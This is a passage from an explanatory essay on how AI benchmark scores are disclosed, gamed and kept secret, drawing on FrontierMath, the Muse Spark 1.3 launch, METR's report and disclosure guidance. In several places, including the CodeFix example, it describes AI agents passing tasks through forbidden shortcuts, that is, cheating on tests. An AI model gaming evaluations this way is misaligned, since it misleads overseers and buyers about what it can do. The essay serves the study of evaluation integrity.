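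O'Neill also distinguishes transparency from communication. Transparency only makes material public, and people with little time or expertise often can't find, understand or assess it. A procurement manager is unlikely to learn much from thousands of pages of agent records. This is a good reason not to treat publication as sufficient, but disclosure can still help people who never read the records. A few specialists can examine them and report their findings in plain language, though this only helps readers who have some reason to trust the specialists.

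Requiring openness can make the published material less informative. In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), Nguyen discusses O'Neill's warning that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth" or write bland reports. A developer could respond to a disclosure rule with a long document that avoids the important facts. An outside audit doesn't automatically solve this. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

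The evidence that disclosure protects trust in AI scores is indirect. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada writes that revealing an evaluator's interests can be critical to building trust, but it offers no measurements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how much benchmark papers disclose but did not measure how readers respond, and they make "no claim that disclosure implies a trustworthy result". Kaplan and Irvin found a change in what trials reported but did not measure whether doctors' belief in them changed.

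A direct experiment would show buyers a set of real scores, including some that the researchers knew were inflated. A randomly chosen half of the buyers would also see how the developers had obtained each score. By O'Neill's standard, disclosure would have worked if this half trusted the inflated scores less than the other buyers did, and the sound scores at least as much. It would have failed if trust rose for all the scores, including the inflated ones.

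## What evaluators are asked to disclose, and what they report

Showing buyers how a developer obtained a score requires some agreement on what to disclose. In 2026, government bodies published three overlapping sets of guidance on this, none of them binding. Most published scores come with much less information than these bodies ask for.

### Three sets of guidance

The shortest answer comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, whose post belongs to a series by members of the international network of government AI institutes. It proposes that every evaluator report at least:

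- the purpose of the evaluation and the situations its results apply to
- the method, meaning what the evaluator measured and how
- the model or system tested, with its version and settings
- the uncertainty and limitations of the result
- any conflicts of interest

Some of these disclosures require a lot of detail. If another language model graded the answers, the evaluator should give that model's version and prompt, and explain to what extent people checked its grades. The evaluator should also say when it created the test items, because some correct answers, such as who is prime minister of Canada, change over time.

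NIST AI 800-2 is guidance for technical staff who run automated benchmarks at developers, outside evaluators and companies that use AI. CAISI wrote it, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In one comment, researchers at Princeton argued that evaluators should make reliability a main objective as well as accuracy.

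The third document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which the network's members completed in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it after a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's guidance and still cites the January draft rather than a final version. In November, NIST released a separate draft on another type of test, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.

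The three documents differ mainly in scope. Canada's list applies to any evaluation, including those that people grade. The other two cover automated tests, and the network leaves tests of agents largely to other guidance, although the set-up can affect agents' scores especially strongly. The network also wrote for outside evaluators, whereas developers run many of the tests in their own launch tables. Its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, but the network asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could use this record to spot gradual tuning that can unintentionally inflate a score.

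All five items on Canada's list describe a single evaluation. Selective reporting involves several evaluations, so a developer could complete the list for the best of 27 versions without mentioning the other 26.

### What each item would expose

The table adds the items needed to detect selective reporting, and matches each item to the form of gaming it would expose.

| Item to disclose | Gaming it would expose | What it could miss |
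|---|---|---|
| Number of versions tested, and how the developer chose one | Publishing the best of many scores | Informal tests during development |
| Every benchmark run, with all results | Publishing only the favourable benchmarks | Benchmarks the developer avoided because it expected to do badly |
| Contamination checks, with the share of items found and the score without them | Training on test items | Paraphrases and imitations |
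| Practice tasks that resemble the benchmark | Training for the format of the test | Whether the practice also taught the real skill |
| Harness, tools, prompts and limits | Tailoring the harness to the test, or supplying answers through it | Material hidden in software that nobody inspects |
| Attempts per item, and the aggregation rule | Presenting a best-of-several score as a single-attempt score | Earlier runs that the evaluator discarded |
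| Items left out, and why | Dropping items the model fails | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Rule for counting cheating, and the number of runs affected | Counting forbidden shortcuts as successes | Cheating that nobody detected |
| Who built, ran and paid for the test, and who had seen its items | Early access to test items, or a test that favours its funder | The size of any bias |

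Outside evaluators can report the harness, the attempts and the rule for cheating from their own records, but they can usually only repeat what the developer says about the number of versions and the contents of the training data.

The number of versions tested also needs a definition. A team that makes 30 small changes and checks the score after each could claim to have tested one version or 30. Readers trying to adjust for luck need a count of every version whose score could have influenced the choice.

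### One score written out in full

Suppose a developer announces that its model scores 83% on CodeFix, an imaginary benchmark of 100 software repair tasks. A full record might look like this.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how well the model repairs Python projects. The result may not apply to other languages |
| Benchmark | CodeFix 1.2, all 100 tasks, with the standard grader |
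| Model | The version released to customers, tested on 5 March at high reasoning effort |
| Harness | The developer's own, with a command line, no web access and one hour per task. In the benchmark's standard harness, the model passed 75 tasks |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Result | 83 passes, with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89% |
| Cheating | Reviewers found forbidden shortcuts in four passing runs. The 83 passes include them |
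| Contamination | A text search found ten of the tasks in the training data. The model passed all ten, without shortcuts |
| Versions tested | Six. The developer released the one with the highest score |
| Other benchmarks | Five, with all results in the same report |
| Interests | The developer ran and paid for the test. A university group built the benchmark independently |

A reader can now recalculate the score. Without the ten contaminated tasks, 90 remain, and the model passed 73 of them. Four of those passes involved cheating, which leaves 69 legitimate passes out of 90, or 77%. The 77% may be slightly too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of those four tasks without cheating.

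Luck also affected the choice of version. If the six versions were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest scorer would add about 6 points on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, it would add about 3. The best estimate of the model's success rate on similar tasks in this harness is therefore about 71 to 74%, with a chance error of several points either way. The result in the standard harness suggests that customers who use different software will get a lower score.

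Most readers don't need the whole table, so the developer could put the most important facts beside the score: "83 of 100 tasks (95% interval 74 to 89%), own harness, one attempt, best of six versions; 77% without contaminated tasks or cheating."

### How much reports contain in practice

For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a public tool that gathers scores from many sources and shows what information is missing. To decide what a report should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about their needs.

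The tool traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to its accuracy, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family. The tool also checks whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree with it.

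The tool lets researchers see a list of the missing settings and shows other readers a plain warning, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It doesn't grade or rank developers by how much they disclose.

Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. The median benchmark documented 10.7% of the recommended information, equivalent to three of 28 fields.

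Developers' own reports included the fewest basic settings. The database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. Much of the information comes from automatically generated summaries, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A benchmark with a thorough paper but no such summary could look almost undocumented. Some results come directly from evaluation software, which can record settings automatically. This may explain part of the outside evaluators' advantage. The study is strong evidence that readers can't find this information in one place, but weaker evidence that nobody published it.

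For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely compare two sources. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported results on the same measure, and in 94 of those (52%) the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't allow for chance, which could explain some of the differences on small tests. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores found much closer agreement, but GPQA has a simple harness that leaves less room for scores to differ.

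Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked at fewer reports in more detail. Despite the title of their study, only eight of the 12 papers they audited introduced agent benchmarks. The other four introduced older benchmarks with fixed questions or short programming problems, such as MMLU and GSM8K. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed:

- the benchmark's version, the items used and the grader
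- the harness, for agent benchmarks only
- the model's settings and the date of the test
- the cost of running it
- the number and types of failure

The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the older type averaged 0.66. The original 2023 version of SWE-bench scored only 0.20. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, so readers couldn't tell whether a score came from one cheap attempt or an expensive search through many. None gave a fixed identifier for the exact software environment either. Some gave a label, but a label can later point to different software.

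The agent papers' average is lower than the older benchmarks' because of items other than the harness, especially cost and the description of the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness item pulled the agent papers' average down, since the older benchmarks don't have a harness. But by their own figures, the agent papers averaged 0.44 on that item, so removing it would lower the papers' overall average to 0.36.

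The audit is a pilot, and a second auditor could reasonably change several of the scores. It covers the papers that introduced these benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much developers disclose when they launch models today. Its most useful finding, which doesn't depend on the exact scores, is that the auditor found no false statements and every zero was for something left out. If most gaps are oversights, software that records settings automatically would help more than stricter reviewers.

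Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could earn a perfect score by disclosing everything on their list and still use the wrong benchmark, an unsuitable comparison or a model trained on the test. A paper that scores 0.20 may still describe careful work. Their list also has no item for contamination or for the number of versions tested, so a paper could get full marks without disclosing two of the main forms of gaming.

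### The Muse Spark 1.3 launch

Meta's launch of Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026 is a current example of disclosure in a product announcement. The table gives the results from Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*. The labels "max" and "xhigh" refer to reasoning effort, and max is the higher setting.

| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
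|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal-AA v2, office work | 1754 | 1615 | 1710 | 1824 |
| JobBench, professional tools | 64.9 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0, computer use, partial credit | 66.9 | 47.6 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, all or nothing | 32.0 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| DeepSearchQA, web research | 90.3 | 85.9 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| Agentic IF Index, following instructions (internal) | 57.8 | 46.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
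| AutomationBench, business processes | 49.6 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| MRCR, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 98.5 | 66.3 | 91.5 | – |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 98.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1, long coding tasks | 75.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWEAtlas, questions about code | 59.4 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

Meta published unfavourable results for its model, Muse Spark 1.3, as well as favourable ones. A rival leads on five of the 11 benchmarks, including Meta's own internal test. On OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 is ahead if partly completed tasks earn credit, and Muse Spark 1.3 is ahead if they don't. Meta published both results, so readers can choose the scoring rule that suits their use.

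The page gives no harness, number of attempts or confidence interval for any of these scores. But the launch post, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), links to a separate report on methods. According to Marie, Meta is "explicit" in that report about where its comparison scores came from. Some were Meta's own results, and others came from official leaderboards or rival developers. On DeepSWE, Meta tested its own model and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) noted that Meta's score was not on that leaderboard two days after the launch.

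Meta's model led Claude Opus 5 by 1.4 points on DeepSWE. If the two models had answered separate sets of tasks, distinguishing this lead from chance would have taken about 7,400 tasks per model. Fewer tasks would be enough if both models answered the same ones, but readers would need each model's result on every task to calculate how many.

The table also compares the new Muse Spark at its max setting with the old one at xhigh, so readers can't tell how much of the 20-point rise on DeepSWE came from the improved model and how much from the higher setting. Customers couldn't use the max setting at launch because Meta was still testing its safety. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Artificial Analysis gave the available xhigh version 61 on its overall index, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66.

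Other companies' announcements gave quite different scores for the same models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. On OSWorld, Anthropic reported 75.4% and Meta 68.3%. Meta's figure was higher on AutomationBench and lower on OSWorld, so these examples don't suggest that it consistently understated its rival's ability. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in benchmark versions, harnesses, tools or scoring.

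These differences are easier to interpret when a developer publishes its rule for choosing rivals' scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that, for the first Muse Spark, Meta generally used either a rival's own score or Meta's reproduction of it, whichever was more favourable. This rule tends to favour rivals, so a lead over them is more convincing.

The launch partly supports the complaint that companies publish scores with little information. Meta disclosed the sources of its comparisons, but in a separate document that many readers of the table would never open.

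### What the law requires

Two laws require some developers to report evaluations, but neither sets general rules for the scores in a launch table.

Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test those models by standardised, up-to-date methods and document their evaluation strategy, including its criteria and metrics. The Act does not require developers to publish this documentation.

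The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in how the evaluator ran it. Developers that sign the code send their full risk report on a model to the AI Office, but publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

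California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to disclose more publicly. It applies its strictest reporting rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about the risks of models it uses internally. The company may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Each violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

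A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon could fall under both laws. SB 53's duty to publish would not cover a coding score in an advertisement, and the EU's documentation rules would not require the developer to explain the score to customers. General laws against misleading advertising may still apply, but they don't specify what an evaluation report must contain.

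### Cost, rigid forms and box-ticking

The most practical objection to fuller reporting is that it takes work. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists are demanding to complete, often duplicate information from other documents, and have been adopted by few evaluators in the past. Moghadasi and Ghaderi reply that software can automate most of the reporting. They wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two existing harnesses, which save a record of the settings after every run. Once an addition is installed, each new record takes almost no effort, and the team can use the records to find its own mistakes.

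This answers the objection for settings, tools and running costs, but searching training data for test items and reviewing thousands of runs for cheating still take substantial computing or staff time. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests matching the amount of disclosure to the system's risks and likely impact. A university group testing a small model would then have less to report than a company launching a leading one.

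Canada's post supports templates but warns that overly rigid rules may encourage gaming or limit innovation. For example, a form designed for multiple-choice tests would have no space for evaluators to explain how they counted an agent's cheating. Reuel and colleagues therefore let evaluators leave fields blank and show readers what is missing.

This flexibility also lets a developer leave out the most revealing item. Every entry in their database left blank the fields for a link to a plan published in advance and for whether the benchmark is still maintained. Blank fields may not worry readers much, since people in experiments often fail to treat missing information as bad news. Leaderboards can be stricter without waiting for a law. They could refuse scores submitted without a record of the settings, much as Terminal-Bench now requires full records of every passing run.

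Developers may also fill in every field without providing useful information. The software that checks Moghadasi and Ghaderi's records would accept a temperature of 999, because it tests only whether each entry is present and of the right type. Even so, investigators can check specific entries against a developer's own records, which could show that it tested 27 versions but reported six. If the form has no field for the number of versions, the developer can hide the other tests without making a false statement.

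## What to keep secret, and who checks

Evaluators can't publish everything about a benchmark, because developers can train on the test items once they are public. In 2023 GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and Truong, Wang and colleagues cite it in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* as a sign that the model had memorised the older problems.

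Developers can also exploit published rules. A developer that knows a leaderboard averages scores across tasks can work out which few tasks to train on. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to appeal to Arena's voters. Evaluators therefore have to decide which facts readers need and which mainly help developers game the test.

### Private items and a public design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for matching a model's output to an answer, and the rule for combining results into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, so that readers could judge whether a "reasoning" test measures reasoning without developers being able to train on its questions.

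The division is least convincing for scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count the aggregation rule as content and conclude, when discussing Arena, that evaluators should hide it, but elsewhere in the paper they list scoring criteria among the things to publish. Readers need to know the aggregation rule because the same three attempts can produce a score of 40% or 78%, depending on the rule. One compromise is to hide details such as pass marks and item weights during the test and publish them with the results.

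The table summarises the five tests that Truong and colleagues compare.

| Test | Private | Public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Questions in current use | Test specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Its security relies on people's limited memory |
| NIST's face recognition test | Test images, often even after the test | Protocols, error rates and results for each company | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
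| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Questions and scoring thresholds | Subject areas and general method | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| HELM, Stanford's evaluation project | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items | Prompts, model outputs and scoring code | Developers can train on the items |
| Arena | Users' prompts, until they type them | The rating method and some of the votes | Developers can tune models to voters' taste |

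Whether readers should accept a secret test depends heavily on who runs it. The SAT and the face recognition test come closest to the recommended model, and many people already trust the institutions behind them. NIST sells no face recognition software, and its reports have covered unwelcome findings such as differences in error rates between demographic groups. SEAL keeps its questions just as private, but Scale AI's training data may resemble its own tests, which would give its clients an advantage, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the questions.

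Truong and colleagues praise Arena for releasing all its prompts, answers and votes, but Arena now shares only a fraction of them. Their ratings of how much people trust each test are their own judgements. They did not measure whether publishing a test's design makes anyone trust its scores.

### How uncertainty can discourage gaming

The case for secrecy also draws on economic theory. Truong and colleagues apply a 2020 result by Braverman and Garg about classifiers, programs that sort people or things into groups. Loan applicants, for instance, may change details of their finances to get a classifier's approval. Braverman and Garg measure a classifier's efficiency as its accuracy minus what people spend on such changes, and prove that in their model the most efficient classifier must include some randomness.

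Suppose a customer will sign a $5 million contract for any model that scores at least 80. A developer's model scores 78, and drilling it on the test's format would add two points at a cost of $1.5 million. If the items are fixed and the developer knows the result in advance, drilling secures the contract and leaves the developer with $3.5 million after the cost of drilling.

Suppose the evaluator draws fresh, hidden items for each test, so that a model with a true score of 78 passes 30% of the time and one with a true score of 80 passes 50% of the time. Drilling then raises the chance of a contract by only 20 percentage points, which is worth $1 million on average, so it no longer pays. The drawback is that the customer will sometimes reject a good model and accept a worse one.

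This works only if the developer can't keep trying. A model with a 30% chance of passing each attempt will pass at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, without any drilling. Chance therefore helps a developer that tests many versions and publishes the best score, as on Arena. An evaluator that uses hidden, changing items also needs to limit attempts or publish every attempt.

### Hiding the weights

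Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied a different kind of secrecy, in which people know what an evaluator measures but not how much each part counts. In the scheme Truong and colleagues describe, the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and says it will choose between them at random. People who dislike risk then spread their effort across all the parts.

Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a model's coding and writing. Each week adds either 1.1 points to its coding score or 1 point to its writing score. If the evaluator announces that the overall score is the average of the two, the developer gains the most by spending all ten weeks on coding, which raises the overall score by 5.5 points. The evaluator could correct for this by giving writing more weight, but only if it knew which ability was easier for this developer to improve.

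Instead, the evaluator announces that one ability will count for 80% and the other for 20%, and that it will choose which at random.

| How the developer spends its time | Gain if coding counts for 80% | Gain if writing counts for 80% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks on coding | 8.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Five weeks on each | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.25 |

Dividing the time gives up a quarter of a point on average but removes nearly all the risk. A cautious developer will accept that, but one that cares only about the average will still spend all its time on coding. Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights can work better than the best open scheme when the person being evaluated dislikes risk and knows more than the evaluator about their own strengths.

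AI developers may not meet the first condition. If first place on a leaderboard is worth far more than second, a developer may prefer a gamble that could put it clearly ahead.

An evaluator could also leave a rule undecided until after the test. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) show that leaving parts of a contract open is often best when some aspects of performance can't be verified. But an evaluator who sets a benchmark's pass mark after seeing the scores could choose one that favours a particular developer. Choosing the pass mark in advance and keeping it hidden avoids this, provided that the evaluator can later prove the mark didn't change.

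### When secrecy discourages real improvement

In these models, people use information about a test mainly to game it. But developers may also use it to improve their AI systems. If a benchmark for customer-service systems gives marks for correct refund advice and its designers don't say so, an honest developer won't know to work on that advice.

Secrecy can also favour some developers over others. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) model groups whose members share what they have learned about a hidden classifier. In their model, groups with different information differ in how well they can improve. The same could happen if developers compared their scores on a fixed hidden test, or if one large company submitted many models and inferred what the test rewarded. A small laboratory with one submission would learn much less.

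Hidden rules can also make the evaluation itself less accurate, a loss that Ghalme and colleagues (2021) call the "price of opacity". It arises particularly when the designer doesn't know what people believe about the hidden rule. For example, developers who wrongly think a test rewards long answers may all train their models to write at length, and the designer may not have allowed for that.

This theory supports hiding the exact questions and answers, because knowing them helps a developer game the test much more than it helps them build a better model. It gives little support for hiding which ability the test measures, because developers need to know that to improve it. These results all come from simplified models of classifiers or rewards, so they don't show how large either effect would be on a real AI benchmark.

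### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, shows the harm in keeping more than the problems secret. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems private to prevent contamination, but it also didn't disclose that OpenAI was paying for them.

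Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

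Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a partner, but didn't disclose until its later statement that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement either. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically. It promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

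Keeping the problems secret protected the test from contamination. Hiding the sponsor didn't, and it kept readers from learning that OpenAI, which was advertising its score, was the only developer with the answers. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its o3 score accurately. But he wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

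The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even this test would be inadequate, because OpenAI would still own and see the held-out problems. A company that has the problems but not the official solutions can still pay mathematicians to solve the problems or to write similar ones for training.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model and, on 18 April 2025, published a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

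Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed OpenAI's higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which give a model much more computing power for each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's result. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the released model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that the released model was different from the pre-release version it had tested on its own puzzles.

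Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness. OpenAI tested o3 on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

Any of these explanations could be true even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. If the released model had memorised the solutions that OpenAI held, it would probably have scored much higher than 10% in Epoch AI's test. But outsiders couldn't determine how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap, because they had neither the problems nor the December model. A reader who saw only "25%" had no reason to expect the released model to score 10%.

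### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch AI has since compared OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro. FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems.

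| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI does not have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |

If the models had memorised solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the first column. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems, perhaps because the held-out ones happened to be easier. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". The 20 held-out problems also partly answer Romer's objection, since Epoch AI has withheld both the problems and their solutions from OpenAI.

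On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. Epoch AI reports that this difference isn't statistically significant. But the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points, and the test can't rule out substantial inflation. Even if Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to half of the 290 problems, the margin would still be about 11 points.

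### Errors that outsiders couldn't find

Private items also get less scrutiny. Epoch AI once had experts review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time and found that about one in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

The corrected version came out on 12 June, about 19 months after the benchmark's launch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, about eight times the share the earlier review had suggested. Every score before the update came from a test with these faults, and readers could inspect only a dozen public problems.

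Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that it's sound either. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had at least as many faults as FrontierMath's problems. But SWE-bench Pro's users could examine the tasks, complain about them and check the repairs, whereas FrontierMath's readers had to wait for Epoch AI to find the errors itself.

### How a test can leak through the developer's own service

Private items can still leak when an evaluator tests a model through its developer's service. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after having trouble with OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Both the website and the API send questions to OpenAI's computers, so those computers received the questions, including the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from the company.

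This doesn't show that OpenAI kept or used those problems. But a developer's servers can record every test question in a single run, and the developer could then have someone solve the questions and train its next model on the solutions. Truong and colleagues point out that this risk is smaller for the SAT, because a student remembers only a few questions.

Evaluators can avoid the developer's service if the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. For data security, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company, Fireworks, after checking on public benchmarks that the model did equally well there. But Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which made the score less precise.

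The developer of a closed model could send it to the evaluator. In an earlier NIST test of software for analysing AI models, participants submitted their programs and NIST ran them on a machine with no network connection, so the test items couldn't leave the machine during the run. A developer of a leading model may be unwilling to send its model, because the weights are among its most valuable secrets.

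The remaining options are weaker. A contract can forbid the developer to store test items, but outsiders usually can't check whether the developer complies. Scale AI excludes a model from SEAL if it may already have seen the prompts through an API. This protects the first result but makes it hard to test a developer's later models on the same questions. An evaluator can also retire each set of items after one use, which is secure but expensive.

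### Outside evaluators that need the developer's permission

An outside evaluator reduces the risk that a developer will choose settings or score disputed answers in its own favour. But the evaluator may depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish, and each kind of dependence creates a different risk.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually open about the last of these. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. In return, OpenAI gave METR access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. An evaluator that refused such terms might have been able to say much less about the model.

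METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone, and METR is free to publish any part of the evaluation that relies only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

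The right to block a report matters even if a developer never uses it. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations and blocks the two worst. The eight published reports can all be accurate, but readers will get too favourable a picture of the developer's models, just as they do when a company publishes only its best benchmark scores. METR's account gives no sign that OpenAI blocked anything, but by publishing the terms, METR at least let readers know that OpenAI could have.

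METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that the model was not far beyond existing ones. If those scores had been private and had pointed to a dangerous leap in ability, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so publicly.

A developer can pay for an evaluation without controlling the result. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and provided computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and said that it publishes all results "regardless of performance". xAI had no right to suppress the score, and Epoch AI reported just 2% on Tier 4. The payment could still have influenced choices that readers can't see.

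Calling an evaluator "independent" leaves out most of what readers need to know. A report should also disclose who paid for the evaluation, who had seen the test items, what information the developer supplied, and whether the developer could block publication.

### Different information for different readers

Evaluators can disclose more to some people than to others. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, and trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations can see more sensitive material. Developers may need full details of any weaknesses so that they can fix them.

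An evaluator that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could publish its method, a general description of the questions, and harmless examples. A government institute could examine the real questions, and the developer could see which requests got past its safeguards.

For ordinary benchmarks, Canada's post recommends publishing some items and having an impartial third party keep the rest private. Evaluators can then compare the public score with an uncontaminated score from the held-out items. Because developers can also train on imitations of published items, the post says evaluators need to withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially, but it doesn't specify the exact proportion.

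FrontierMath shows that access to private test items also has to be fair. If just one developer can see them, the test is secret only from that developer's competitors and critics.

### Publishing the items after the test

Another solution is to keep the items secret during the test and publish them afterwards. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose such a system, called PeerBench, and have built a prototype. Its tests come from many independent contributors, called validators, who put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. A round would last about a month:

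1. Each validator writes private questions and a way to score them.
2. The validator publishes a hash of this material, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Other people can't recover the questions from the code, but any later change to the questions would produce a different code.
3. The validator tests the models and publishes hashes of their answers.
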